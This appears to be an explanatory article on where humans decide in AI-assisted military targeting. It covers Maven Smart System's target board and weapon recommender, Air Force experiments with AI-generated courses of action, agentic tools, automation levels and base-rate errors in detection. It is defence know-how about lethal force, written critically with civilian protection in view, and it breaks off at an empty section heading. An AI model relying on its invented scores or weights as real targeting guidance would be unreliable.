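# Human decision points in AI-enabled targeting: investigating, handing off to remotely piloted aircraft, and approving a strike

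## What is a targeting chain, and where do people decide in it?

A targeting chain is the sequence of steps by which an armed force notices a possible target, identifies it, strikes it and checks the result. Soldiers usually call it a kill chain. People once did nearly all of the noticing and sorting, but software now does much of it. Programs scan satellite images and drone video, label what they find, and show a person a list or a proposed response. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which American forces use, is the best-known example.

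That person must then choose whether to investigate further, hand the matter to the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft (an uncrewed aircraft flown from the ground, such as the MQ-9 Reaper), or start the process for a kinetic strike, which is an attack using physical force, such as from a missile or bomb. A step where the process should not continue until a person chooses is called a decision point, and a targeting chain has several.

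American forces used AI to direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours during the 2026 war with Iran, according to a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. That averages about one target every three minutes, but people may have spent longer on each one. Many teams work at once, and the campaign drew on decades of stored data, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI. The paper also observes that public attention has gone mostly to the technology, and far less to the people and procedures around it.

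### The six steps, followed with one truck

American forces divide the chain into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The phrase goes back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then Air Force chief of staff, predicted that early in the next century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's surface. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the remark became an unofficial Air Force slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* gives a plain public account of the steps. It is official guidance from November 2021, and the LeMay Center's *Air Force Doctrine Smart Book* (2026) still lists it as current.

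In a hypothetical example, an army is fighting near a town from which its enemy has fired rockets. A program that compares satellite images flags a truck beside a warehouse at the edge of the town as a possible rocket carrier. The truck may be carrying rockets or something harmless, such as flour.

So far the army has only a detection, which is a label the software has put on something in the sensor data and that nobody has confirmed. In this step, called find, staff decide whether to pursue the detection. They can send it forward for quick action, pass it to the planners who prepare later strikes, keep looking, or discard it. If the warehouse turns out to belong to a hospital, they can also add it to the no-strike list, the register of places that forces may not attack.

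Fixing the truck means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. Someone has to decide whether to divert a camera from another task to look at it. Staff in the air operations centre can often make that decision themselves, but sometimes it goes to the air commander. Then someone has to decide whether the evidence is enough for positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful military target. Staff also estimate how long the truck will stay within reach, and that estimate determines how quickly the later steps must happen.

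Meanwhile the truck drives off. Tracking it means keeping a sensor on it continuously. Suppose it goes under a road bridge and two similar trucks come out. The earlier identification is now weak evidence about either truck. The U.S. Air Force tells its staff to repeat the fix step, and possibly the find step, if they lose the track. Judging whether this is still the same truck is a decision, though it is easy to miss because it looks like mere watching.

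The fourth step is confusingly called "target". Staff check the truck against the no-strike list and other restrictions. They estimate collateral damage (the harm a strike is expected to do to civilians and civilian objects) and work out which aircraft or gun could hit the truck, and with which munition. They then draw up one or more courses of action, which are proposed responses that usually name an asset, a route, a time and an effect. A commander approves one or refuses, and this is the decision most people have in mind when they ask whether a human decided to strike. This step can be the longest because it has the most requirements.

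People still make decisions after a strike is approved. In the engage step, the crew must receive and understand the order, and someone must confirm again that the truck is hostile. If a school bus pulls up alongside, the crew can hold fire. In the assess step, staff study what the strike did, and someone decides whether to strike again.

In practice, the steps can overlap. When an armed remotely piloted aircraft spots the truck itself, the find and fix steps can happen almost together, and the U.S. Air Force says the target and engage steps may then proceed "without a lengthy coordination and approval process". One crew and the people it is in radio contact with may then make decisions that several people in different rooms would otherwise have made.

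Haste can also leave a person at a decision point with little real part in the decision. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, illustrates this in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a story about a fictional strike. Software scores a man seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence and confirms the score after looking at only part of it. Airwars wrote the story as a warning. It is a fair illustration of the problem, but not evidence of how often it happens.

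### Planned days ahead, or found this morning

How much time people have to decide depends largely on whether the strike was planned. Deliberate targeting covers targets known early enough to go into a plan. In the air war, that plan is the air tasking order, a daily document that assigns aircraft to missions. Each order covers about 24 hours and takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare, so a headquarters usually works on five at once, from setting objectives for the newest to assessing the oldest. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up too late to be included in the plan. The truck is a dynamic target, while the warehouse could be a deliberate one if analysts had been studying it for a fortnight.

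Deliberate and dynamic targeting differ in how much time is available, and that affects where in the chain people decide. The U.S. Air Force calls it a mistake to equate deliberate targeting with buildings and dynamic targeting with vehicles. Planners can schedule strikes on many mobile targets, and a building can become an urgent target within an afternoon. For a planned mission, the senior commander approves the target in advance, and the authority to engage then normally passes to the crew, within the rules they have received. The main decision may be days old when the bomb falls, and the remaining work is to check that it still holds. For a dynamic target, the whole chain, including approval, may have to be completed in minutes, and the crew often needs clearance from a controller before it can attack.

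The Air Force acknowledges that staff in a hurry give less thought to fuse settings and direction of attack, and that they may divert an aircraft carrying a less suitable weapon. Each of these can raise the risk of a failed mission, collateral damage, or harm to friendly troops.

Dynamic targeting, the hurried version of the process, may be the norm rather than the exception. In *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, Mark Odom, a retired brigadier general, reports that in multiple large U.S. Army exercises, divisions uniformly abandoned their deliberate plan on the day and struck targets as they found them. They did not record the damage from each method separately, so they could not tell which one worked. This evidence comes from exercises rather than war, but Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff forecast a similar pattern in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*,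 a U.S. Army War College paper. Against a major army, they expect thousands of targets a day, many of them vehicles that will have moved since planners last saw them. They therefore expect work to shift steadily from the deliberate process to the dynamic one.

### Who decides what

Six people matter most in the truck's case.

The imagery analyst decides what the picture shows, and so whether the software's label fits the truck. The software operator decides how to respond to the detection, or which response to propose to someone senior. The approval authority, the commander entitled to authorise this particular strike, decides whether it goes ahead. The legal adviser, a judge advocate in American forces, decides what advice to give that commander on the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when and how forces may fight), but does not decide on the strike. The remote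 pilot, who flies the aircraft and releases its weapons, decides whether the conditions of the clearance still hold at the moment of release. The sensor operator, who works the camera and the targeting laser, decides where to look and what to report, including anything that ought to stop the attack.

These are roles, and one person may fill two of them. Who holds the approval authority also varies. The U.S. Air Force wants the authority to engage a dynamic target to sit with whichever command post has the best information and a direct line to the crew, so the air commander may delegate it, for example to the chief of the combat operations division. For certain sensitive targets, the authority sits at a level above the joint force commander.

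Three principles of the law of war apply all along the chain. Distinction requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. So someone has to ask whether the truck carries rockets, who is near it, and whether another look would resolve any doubt.

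### Three choices, and one that a menu may leave out

We can separate three choices for the operator with the truck on the screen: investigate further, hand the truck off, or coordinate a strike. A handoff transfers a target, and the duty to watch or act on it, from one person or team to another. In this case, the receiving team is the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft. These three choices are a scheme for analysis, and no publicly described system shows its operator exactly these options.

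A fourth choice is to drop the matter, as staff at the find step can do with any detection. But a menu that listed only actions would have no button for this, so an operator who had concluded that the truck was carrying flour would have to pick "investigate" again or leave the alert unanswered.

The choices differ most in how reversible they are. Investigating is the easiest to undo. If a second look shows that the truck is carrying sacks of flour, nobody is hurt and operators can return the camera to its earlier task. But investigating interrupts that task, and the truck may leave in the meantime.

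A handoff can also be reversed until the aircraft releases a weapon, though less completely. The crew receives a description along with the coordinates, and a "possible rocket carrier" can easily reach them as "the rocket truck". Withdrawing the tasking does not correct that impression. If the aircraft is armed, the handoff also shortens the remaining steps to a strike because, as noted above, one aircraft can carry out nearly all of them.

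A commander can cancel a strike until the crew releases the weapon. With some guided weapons, the crew can still steer the weapon away for a few seconds after release.

Dropping the matter looks like the safest choice, and it is usually easy to reverse if someone can find the truck again. But if the truck was carrying rockets and the enemy fires them that evening, the mistake is as final as a wrongful strike. The operator therefore can't tell which choice is right by asking which is easiest to reverse. But the harder a choice is to reverse, the surer the operator should be before making it, so a strike should require far more certainty than a second look.

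### Decision support, autonomous weapons and "the loop"

The program that marked the truck is a decision-support system: software that finds, sorts or recommends but leaves the act to a person. The U.S. Department of Defense's policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon falls between the two. It is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and identify possible targets by itself and alert the operator to them. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so it seems to leave out a program that only sorts pictures.

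David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who was the principal planner of the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. That distinction is hard to apply to target selection, which the directive defines as identifying a target for engagement. Suppose software picks one truck out of ten thousand vehicles, ranks it first and proposes a missile, and the operator presses "confirm". Formally, the operator has selected the target, but the software has done most of what selecting used to involve. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also writes of a gap in which no one can agree on what the larger term, "autonomous weapons", means.

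People often describe the human role with the metaphor of a loop. A human is "in the loop" if the system stops and waits for a person to act, "on the loop" if it carries on unless a person steps in, and "out of the loop" if nobody can step in once it is running. The same machine can change category. A person normally has direct control of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that the U.S. Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles and aircraft. When more threats arrive than a person can handle, the operator switches it to automatic and is then, at most, on the loop.

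The Phalanx example comes from Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, who would like people to stop using the loop metaphor. He worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, and he points out that it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not a human in the loop. He argues that the metaphor suggests constant supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not get. With those missiles, people exercise their judgment beforehand, when a commander authorises force and a pilot fires.

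He seems to be right about missiles. The metaphor fails for a different reason with decision-support software, where a targeting chain has many points at which a person could be in or out of the loop. Lowrance and colleagues propose a software controller that weighs the AI's confidence in a detection against the risk the commander will accept, and lets some detections skip the analyst's re-inspection and go straight to the next stage. They reserve final validation and authorisation for people, which, as they say, guarantees at least one human in the loop for every mission. But the commander who approves the strike on the truck may then be the first person to look at it, and the designers relaxed the earlier checks partly because they knew this final one was there.

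## What does the software show the operator, and how does it rank the options?

How closely anyone looks at the truck before that final approval depends partly on what the screen shows. The best-documented screen belongs to Maven Smart System, which came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort started in 2017 to help analysts search drone video. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir replaced it. "Maven" now covers a whole programme, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Some of the programme's software recognises and labels objects in images. Maven Smart System is the map-based platform that displays those labels alongside other intelligence and lets people act on them.

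The military wanted such a filter because it collects far more than people can look at. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that an analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. Maven also combines many kinds of data. In 2024 the version at U.S. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown a lot since. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said his people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

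An operator therefore starts from whatever the software has flagged. Anyone with access can open the raw video, but nobody can watch all of it, so if the software misses a truck, people will probably miss it too. The miss rate can change from day to day. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with its developers to improve it. Those soldiers knew the system well, but a newcomer might take an empty patch of map to mean that nothing was there.

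Probasco studied the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the platform through exercises called Scarlet Dragon that progress from simulations to live fire at practice targets. She found that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people could match the performance of an Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000 and that many regard as the most efficient in American history. This hundredfold cut in staff is too large to dismiss, although her paper doesn't explain how performance was measured and firing at practice targets doesn't test the risk to nearby civilians.

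Army leaders hope to go further and have firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to choose one. If 20 people shared those decisions equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each one.

The platform has also spread well beyond specialist cells. A Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September.

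### The March 2026 demonstration, click by click

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, demonstrated Maven at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI*, an illustrated summary of the talk with a transcript, records most of the detail. The target in the demonstration was a car in a parking lot, according to a Business Insider report preserved in Awesome Capital's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026). A truck by a warehouse could replace the car as the target.

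The user first sees a map built on satellite images, with rings marking the range of weapons. The user can turn data feeds on or off, including one that tracks flights. The user then opens live video from an aircraft, where the software draws a coloured box around each vehicle it recognises. The user can look at a box without committing to any action. The boxes are red in Flecto's account of the demonstration and yellow in CSIS's description of the platform.

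The operator then nominates the truck as a target, a process Stanley described as "left click, right click, left click". The right click opens a menu that includes "Nominate to board". Choosing that item is the first act with consequences, because it puts a card for the truck on a target board that everyone in the chain of command can see, and other staff can start working on it. Nobody has approved a strike, and staff can still remove the card, but they now see a nominated target instead of a box around a vehicle.

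A card moves across the board's columns from left to right. The first two columns are "deliberate" and "dynamic", the two kinds of targeting described above. The rest are, in order, "pending pairing", "paired", "in execution", "pending BDA" (battle damage assessment) and "complete". Each move commits the next team to a job. Stanley said every column involves a different type of decision.

None of those columns is named after positive identification, the collateral damage estimate or legal review. Staff may do these checks within one of the columns or in another program, and the ten-minute talk may have left them out. But when the software matched a gun to the target, the card still called the target a "Computer Vision Detection", and the demonstration had not shown anyone confirming that label.

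For the pairing step, Maven's AI Asset Tasking Recommender compares the available weapons and vehicles. The user can adjust how much each of five criteria counts: time to target, distance, fuel, munitions and "AGM match". The last probably refers to the attack guidance matrix, a table in which a commander sets out how to attack each kind of target. In the demonstration, the top match was a Stryker, an armoured vehicle, with a .50-calibre machine gun and 750 rounds, which could engage in 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Accepting the match commits a particular crew to the plan and may take them away from another task.

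These criteria mostly cover whether a weapon can reach the target in time and have the intended effect. Unless the matrix contains some restriction, they don't cover how sure anyone is that the truck carries rockets, or who is standing near it. CSIS notes that the platform can bring information about civilian populations into the same display, so a careful operator can check it. But without a restriction in the matrix, the top match would stay the same even if a family walked up to the truck.

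After the user chooses a weapon, the next click orders the strike. That click commits the crew to carrying out the strike unless someone calls it off. Nobody can divert machine-gun rounds once they are fired.

It is less clear who can make that click. CSIS describes a user who picks the target, compares the weapons, orders the strike and watches the result. Probasco describes software that carries a request up the chain of command for approval, with a display that changes according to the user's role and clearance. Both descriptions can be accurate, since an administrator could give the order button to one person or to many. On stage, Stanley acted as analyst, operator, approval authority and assessor in about two minutes. A real headquarters that gave one person the permissions for all four roles would remove most of the decision points in the chain, possibly without changing what the screens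 show.

The last screen, which records the damage, listed the target as destroyed, functionally destroyed, and struck with no collateral damage, each with a figure of more than 95%. The talk did not explain where such figures come from. Moving the card to "complete" commits the headquarters to stop looking, even though an overhead camera can easily miss people who were inside a building.

Stanley said that the same work once took hours and involved eight or nine separate systems, with "humans literally moving detections left and right". Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes a looser count of "six, eight, ten". Probasco calls the older process riddled with inefficiencies and chances for error. Copying by hand introduced mistakes, and a wrong digit in a coordinate can kill people, so joining the systems probably prevents some wrongful strikes. But the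 old process also happened to give somebody a chance, at every transfer, to notice that the detection was a flour truck.

From early on, the software was meant to take users from picture to target in few steps. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, told the Carnegie Endowment that Cukor wanted a digital map on which a user could click a white dot, get its coordinate and target it.

### Whoever sets the weights has made part of the decision

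Maven's recommender compares weapons for a strike that someone has already proposed. The same arithmetic could rank the broader choices of investigating, handing off and striking. An invented example shows how much the ranking would depend on the settings.

Suppose a program gives each choice two scores from 0 to 1. Speed is how soon the choice would deal with the threat. Certainty is how sure the staff can be, when the choice takes effect, that they are acting on the right object. For the truck, investigating scores 0.2 for speed and 0.9 for certainty. Handing it to the crew of a remotely piloted aircraft scores 0.6 and 0.7. Striking now scores 1.0 and 0.3. The program gives speed a weight *w*, gives certainty the rest, and adds the two:

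score = *w* × speed + (1 − *w*) × certainty

| Weight on speed | Investigate | Hand off | Strike | Top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.44 | Investigate |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.58 | Hand off |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.79 | Strike |

The evidence about the truck is identical in all three rows. The program ranks investigating first when the weight on speed is below one third, handing off first when it is between one third and one half, and a strike first when it is above one half.

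A commander might sensibly set a high weight on a morning when rockets are landing on the town. If nobody changes it back, an operator who sees "strike" at the top of the list that afternoon is seeing a ranking based on the morning's priorities as well as the afternoon's evidence. The operator may not know what the weight is or who chose it. According to Flecto, commanders can tune Maven's recommender, which at least leaves the choice to someone with the authority to make it. In other software, the weight could be a default that an engineer picked before the war.

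The scores are as open to dispute as the weights. Handing off scored 0.7 for certainty because the aircraft's crew would take a closer look before acting. Someone who trusted the camera less might give it 0.5, and then handing off would not rank first at any weight. Nobody can measure certainty precisely enough to show which score is right. A display that shows only the ranking also hides how close the totals are. At a weight of 0.4, handing off beats investigating by only 0.04, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

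A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. In the bottom row, striking ranks first with a certainty of only 0.3 because it is so fast. The law doesn't allow this, because although urgency can limit how much checking is feasible, it does not make an unidentified truck a military target. A designer could account for this by setting a minimum certainty for each option to appear on the list. If a strike required at least 0.9, it would drop out of all three rows, however urgent the situation. The minimum for investigating could be close to zero, because investigating is worthwhile even when certainty is very low.

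Someone still has to set the minimum level of certainty required for a strike, but commanders and lawyers already know how to argue about that. The weight given to speed is much harder to connect to a result such as a dead family or an escaped rocket launcher. The program must also score the option of dropping the matter, or it can never recommend it.

### How good are the machine's options?

The U.S. Air Force has used a series of exercises called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) to test software that proposes responses. DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, covered only the task of picking the best available weapon system to destroy an already identified target. Six companies and one military team watched crews do this without help and had two weeks to build tools for them. Crews using the tools then competed against crews without them.

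The software generated ten courses of action in roughly eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to generate three. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, whose team led the test series, gave these figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

The Pentagon's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the machines generated 30 times as many options as the human-only teams. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. The general's ten-to-three ratio is far smaller, perhaps because he was describing a typical case while the official account was describing the most prolific tools. No commander can read through 300 options for one problem, so something has to rank them first, which again raises the question of weights.

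The software produced options quickly, but the general said they "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave an example in which it proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Cloud can hide a target from such a sensor. The weapon otherwise appeared to suit the target, but the software had not accounted for the weather.

According to the Department of War, the software was about as accurate as the human crews. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. An operator using the unadjusted version would get about three bad options in every ten, and they would look the same as the valid ones. A crew that spends 16 minutes working out three options thinks about each one in the process, but a crew that receives ten in eight seconds still has to check them. A fair comparison would therefore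 include the time needed to check the software's options as well as generate them, but neither account gives that figure.

In DASH 3, in September 2025, operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had an hour to solve several kinds of problem. Some were familiar, such as planning an airstrike or finding somewhere to land aircraft whose base had been damaged, but others were new to most of them, such as protecting a disabled navy ship that was drifting. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force article, reports that evaluators found 97% of the best system's courses of action viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans'. The software took less than a minute, while the people took about 19 minutes.

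Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, acknowledged its limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately pushed the operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but not the other fields involved, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and the people often forgot or misremembered parts of it.

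The winning software also had help from its developers, who had cleaned up every spreadsheet in the briefing and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% describes human performance in general. A fairer comparison would use the best of both or the average of both. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that can be carried out.

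Despite those caveats, the result matters because tired people do face unfamiliar problems in war, and on this evidence about half of their solutions won't work. Software that stores the range of every missile would help them.

Neither account defines "viable" beyond pairing it with "tactically valid", which suggests that evaluators asked whether the plan could work with the forces available. They did not fly the plans. Weather entered the exercise only when organisers announced an effect by hand, such as a closed airfield, so DASH 3 did not really test whether the software still made its earlier mistake with the infrared weapon. A viable plan may also be a poor one. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start from.

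More importantly for the truck case, a viable plan can have the wrong target. DASH 2 began from an identified target, and the published results of DASH 3 don't cover whether software can tell rockets from flour or how many civilians a plan would kill. A commander can therefore learn something from the 97% about a proposal's asset, route and timing, but nothing about whether to strike.

*DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a further exercise in the series, on joint work between the Air Force and the Space Force, had finished by September 2026.

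### Language models and agents

In Stanley's demonstration the user pointed and clicked, but Maven also contains large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which let users type questions in ordinary English. Pigman (2026) writes in *AI at war* that this opened the system to a far wider range of users. Anthropic's model Claude provided this feature in early 2026, though the company's dispute with the Pentagon has put that arrangement in doubt.

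Vice's *Palantir Demos AI to Fight Wars* describes a 2023 demo video in which an operator watching eastern Europe gets an alert that enemy equipment is gathering near friendly troops. The operator asks for details and then what unit it might be. The answer is a guess, so the operator has the system send an MQ-9 Reaper to take pictures, which show a T-80 tank. The operator then asks for ways to attack it. The system offers three options, an F-16 fighter, long-range artillery or Javelin anti-tank missiles, and sends them up the chain of command.

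The display in Palantir's video is the closest published example of the choice between investigating, handing off and striking. All three options appear, but one after another, and the operator must think of each and ask for it. This has an advantage over a menu, because the operator has to decide what to request next. The order is also sensible, since the Reaper goes to look before anyone discusses weapons. But Palantir wrote the script, and the model's guess that there was a tank turns out to be right. The video would have been more instructive if it had shown a wrong guess.

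CSIS describes what language models have since added to the real system. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the American government, said the models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. The models can also take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. An unnamed official at the agency credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition. No published measurement supports either figure, so both are best treated as an insider's impression.

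A model's written answer is harder to check than a box drawn on a video. If the software draws a box around what it identifies as a truck, the operator can look and see whether it is one. But when a model writes that a pattern of truck movements suggests preparations for a rocket attack, the operator would have to check the detections behind that sentence, any of which could be wrong. A good display would link each statement to the images and reports it rests on, though someone would still have to open them.

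Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, produces options without anyone having to ask for them. It uses agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own over a period of time. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are supplying the technology. According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders stay in charge of every decision.

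The part about striking is clear enough, but the part about selecting raises the same difficulty as the ten thousand vehicles. If agents go through everything the sensors collected overnight and present a commander with three developments and a response to each, their selection has already determined what the commander will consider that morning. The commander can reject all three, but can't easily choose a fourth that was never shown. In the click-by-click version of Maven, a person at least started the process by nominating the truck.

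In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a Pentagon intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network said offices across the department are eagerly building their own agents. The official said that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

### Ten levels of automation, and two kinds of approval

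In a 1978 study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a scale for how much a machine does and how much it leaves to a person. Most people now use the version from a 2000 paper by Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. In plain words, the scale is as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
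|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
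| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. At level 5, approval by consent, a person is in the loop and the system fires only if the operator approves. At level 6, veto by exception, the person is only on the loop, and the system fires unless the operator objects. An attentive operator with plenty of time might get the same results from both. But if the operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off by a failed radio link, the target escapes at level 5 and is fired on at level 6. Consent therefore suits cases in which a wrongful strike is the worse mistake, while exception makes more sense when a missile is approaching a ship and waiting for an answer could sink the ship.

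The 2000 paper also argued that one system can operate at different levels for different tasks. Maven does this. Its recommender is at level 4 when it suggests the Stryker as the top match. If approval then sends the order to the crew, that step is at level 5. The tools in the DASH experiments and Agent Network are at level 2 or 3, depending on how many options they show.

Detection ranks much higher on the scale. The software draws boxes around some objects in the imagery and gives no notice of what it passes over. Users can go back to the raw video, so detection is level 8 in principle. But each day's imagery would take 85 years to watch, so in practice it is closer to level 9. Detection determines which trucks come up for approval, so people who call Maven a level 5 system because a human approves each strike are describing only its final steps.

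In conversations in May 2026, Palantir described an arrangement with fewer steps between the approval and the weapon, Rozouvan reports in *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes. Once an operator approves a target, parts of Palantir's software can make the remaining connections from the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on from a phone or tablet.

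A company representative also gave the example of a message sent over Link 16, a military data network, straight into an aircraft's fire-control computer. The pilot would then only need to confirm the attack by releasing the missile. These descriptions come from the supplier, so they are better evidence of what the software can do than of how any air force uses it.

This is still level 5 on the scale, and two people give consent, the soldier and the pilot. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's defence work in the United Kingdom, told Janes that a human remains in the loop and that the system can adapt to how far a military "wants to automate targeting", within legal bounds. The customer therefore largely chooses the level. Two countries could run the same software with very different amounts of human checking, and a country could change the level during a war.

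Maven's recommender has a setting called "Continuous Optimization", which updates its suggestions as the situation changes. This is useful before anyone approves a suggestion, but it can cause a problem afterwards. Suppose a commander agrees to a machine gun against the truck, and a minute later a 500-pound bomb becomes the top match. If the approval covered only the target, the software could go ahead with the bomb under the same approval, even though the blast would be much larger. If the approval named the target, the weapon and the time, it would lapse as soon as any of them changed, and the new proposal would need another decision.

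The two approvals in the Link 16 example may not amount to two independent checks. The soldier may approve the truck believing that the pilot will look at it again before firing. The pilot receives the target in the aircraft's computer, already approved, and may assume that the soldier looked properly. Both may also be relying on a label that came from the software. To refuse with any confidence, the pilot would need to know what the soldier saw, how long ago, and whether anyone has watched the truck since.

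## When should the operator investigate further instead of acting?

An operator who doubts the system's label for the truck can investigate further before handing it off to anyone. A heat-sensing camera may show whether the engine has been running. Older satellite images may show the same truck at the same warehouse every week for a year. An informant in the town may know that a bakery rents the building, and watching longer may show men unloading sacks. A check against the no-strike list may reveal a clinic next door, but it can't show what is in the truck.

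According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Palantir sells software that searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, homes and other civilian buildings. The military customer chooses the radius, the number of checks and which lists to search besides the global no-strike list. The no-strike list can be out of date, so the company would like to add phone locations, aid workers' reports and recent photos from social media. A clear result means only that the software found nothing within that radius on the lists it searched.

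Fewer specialists are now available to question operators' choices. Air Force Times cites a Politico report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the workforce of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one.

The operator is responsible for the question as well as the answer. "Is this still the truck we flagged?" and "Is this truck carrying rockets?" can sound alike over a radio, but a camera crew can answer yes to the first without learning anything about the cargo. Manson, who wrote the book on Project Maven, similarly says in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that AI is only as good as the question people ask of it. A good question includes an alternative, such as what the operator would expect to see if the truck were carrying flour. The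 operator also has to know where the new evidence comes from and decide when to stop looking.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Whether a flag should be trusted depends on how accurate the detector is and how rare real targets are. Suppose the software scans 10,000 vehicles, 2% of which are carrying rockets. It correctly flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Staff then check every flagged vehicle again, using a different source with the same error rates.

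| Stage | Rocket carriers | Harmless vehicles | Share that are rocket carriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles scanned | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Flagged by the software | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Confirmed by an independent second look | 162 | about 25 | 87% |

The detector can catch 90% of rocket carriers and still be wrong about most of the vehicles it flags, because most vehicles are not rocket carriers. Even a small error rate among the 9,800 harmless vehicles can produce far more flags than catching 90% of the 200 rocket carriers.

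Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when evidence arrives, gives the same answer:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more often the evidence appears when the truck is a target than when it isn't. Here it is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. The odds that the truck is a target start at 1 to 49, rise to 18 to 49 after the flag (a 27% probability), and reach 324 to 49 after the second look (87%).

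Even when the second look takes no time, it wrongly clears 18 rocket carriers, in addition to the 20 that the software never flagged. A vehicle that it clears still has nearly a 4% chance of being a rocket carrier, about twice the chance for a vehicle picked at random.

How far an operator can trust a detector's flag depends on what share of the objects in the area are hostile. If half were hostile, a single flag would be right 95% of the time, but if only one in a thousand were, it would be right less than 2% of the time. Manson reports in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that some people in the American military apply this reasoning to a war at sea. They argue that detector errors would matter less there than in a city, because civilian vessels would have had time to leave and most of what remained would be hostile. The argument depends on the civilian vessels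 having left, which the detector cannot establish.

### When a second look adds nothing

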